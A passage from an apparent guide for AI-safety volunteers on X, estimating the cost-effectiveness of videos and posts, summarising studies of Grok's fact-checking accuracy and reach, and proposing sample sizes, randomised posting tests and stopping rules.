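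That unweighted figure allows a rough comparison with X. If a volunteer's hour is worth $30, Miles's channel produced about 960 viewer-minutes for the same cost (32 × 30). The post with 3,000 readers, at 15 seconds each, produces 750 minutes for two hours of work, or 375 an hour. An ordinary post produces about 38 an hour. But Miles has had about ten years to build an audience, and a volunteer's first video might have almost none. Someone with relevant expertise may do more good by checking a script for an established channel than by starting a new one.

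The estimates also change a lot with the inputs. A creator whose short videos scored 18 objected that Abramovitch and Chen had undercounted his viewing time tenfold and overstated his costs threefold, and that the right score was 389. They replied that his costs should include the weeks he had worked unpaid. He also doubted their assumption that people watch a third of a typical video, since viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched only 12 percent.

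*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. This applies at least as strongly to views on X. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. That is only an anecdote, but getting people to work in AI safety matters more than minutes watched.

### Leaving simple facts to Grok

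Anyone on X can tag Grok, the site's AI assistant, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok usually answers within about a minute, so a volunteer who spends an hour checking a simple fact may be repeating Grok's work.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers requests of this kind from January and February 2026. In its main sample, users had questioned 29,294 posts. X displayed a community note on only 3.3 percent of them, while Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note. Grok rated 51.4 percent of the posts on which it reached a clear verdict as true. So people often doubt accurate posts, and a volunteer can help by confirming one in a reply. X wouldn't display a note confirming that a post is accurate, though contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

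Grok's accuracy is hard to state as one number, because professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok-3, a 2025 version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of the same research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, found a wider gap on 100 posts (54.5 versus 64.0 percent). Newer versions of Grok may do better.

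Its answers can also persuade. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But when people knew the answer came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports less encouraging results from an experiment with an older model. The model identified 90 percent of false headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly improve readers' judgement, and readers lost confidence in true headlines that it had wrongly called false.

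*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. People who ask already have some doubt or curiosity. Readers who accept a bad argument have no reason to ask, but a volunteer's reply near the top of a busy thread can reach some of them.

Volunteers can also supply the sources that Grok tends to leave out. Only 30.4 percent of its answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) suggests that Grok has particular trouble with breaking news, so a sourced reply is probably most useful in the first hours after an AI incident. Nobody has measured how well Grok answers weak inferences about AI risk, such as the off-switch argument. Volunteers could sensibly let Grok check simple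 facts and spend their own hours on the reasoning.

Grok's launch may have reduced some volunteer work on Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after the launch, though this comparison can't rule out other causes. If there are fewer raters, each one has more influence over which notes X displays.

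### Measuring results and deciding when to stop

The easiest way to measure what an hour of volunteer work achieves is to keep a spreadsheet with a row for each post, reply or note. Each row should record the link, the views after 24 hours and the minutes spent, including time spent scrolling for something to answer. If the volunteer links to an article, a different tracking link in each reply will count how many people opened the article from that reply. X's public data includes the status of every note.

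Polls are a poor way for one person to detect persuasion. To compare two groups, one that read a post and one that didn't, each group needs about

16 × (spread / shift)²

people for a good chance of detecting the difference. The spread is the standard deviation of their answers. If answers about p(doom) have a spread of 25 points, detecting a 1.3-point shift takes 16 × (25 / 1.3)² ≈ 5,900 people in each group. Asking the same people before and after reduces this. If individual changes have a spread of ten points, about 950 people per group are enough, which is still far more than most volunteers could recruit.

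Volunteers could pool their money to pay for such a survey, with a second round a month later to measure how much of the effect lasts. A single volunteer could wait a month and then ask people who said a reply had changed their mind whether they still hold the new view. Their answers would help show whether the changes people report tend to last, but not how many readers the reply persuaded.

Randomised posting suits outcomes that X counts automatically. A volunteer who worries that their replies spread the posts they answer could list the next 60 posts they would be willing to answer. For each one, they would record the view count and toss a coin to decide whether to reply. A day later, they would compare the growth in views between the posts they answered and the ones they didn't. Medians are safer than averages, and 60 posts are only enough to detect a large effect. The same method can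 test whether replies with a source get more views than replies without one.

Volunteers can also test the critics' worry on themselves. For six weeks, they could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to use X that evening, then record the next day how many pages of a difficult book they read in half an hour. Their expectations may influence the result, because they will know whether they used X the evening before. They would still learn more than they would from a general impression of whether X is bad for them.

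A stopping rule works best if the volunteer writes it down before starting, because one post that spreads can make months of poor results feel worthwhile. For community notes, a reasonable rule is to stop after 25 attempts if none has been displayed. An average writer has only about a 10 percent chance of that result, so a volunteer who gets it is probably choosing unsuitable posts or writing poor notes. The equivalent limit for political notes is 40.

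A volunteer could set aside 20 hours for replies, then continue only if the typical reply reaches more people per hour of work than their own posts do. Otherwise, they can put the next 20 hours into an article or a talk. Harm to the volunteer needs a separate limit. Two weeks of worse sleep or neglected work is enough reason to take a month off, and a credible threat or a published home address is a reason to stop the same day and report it.
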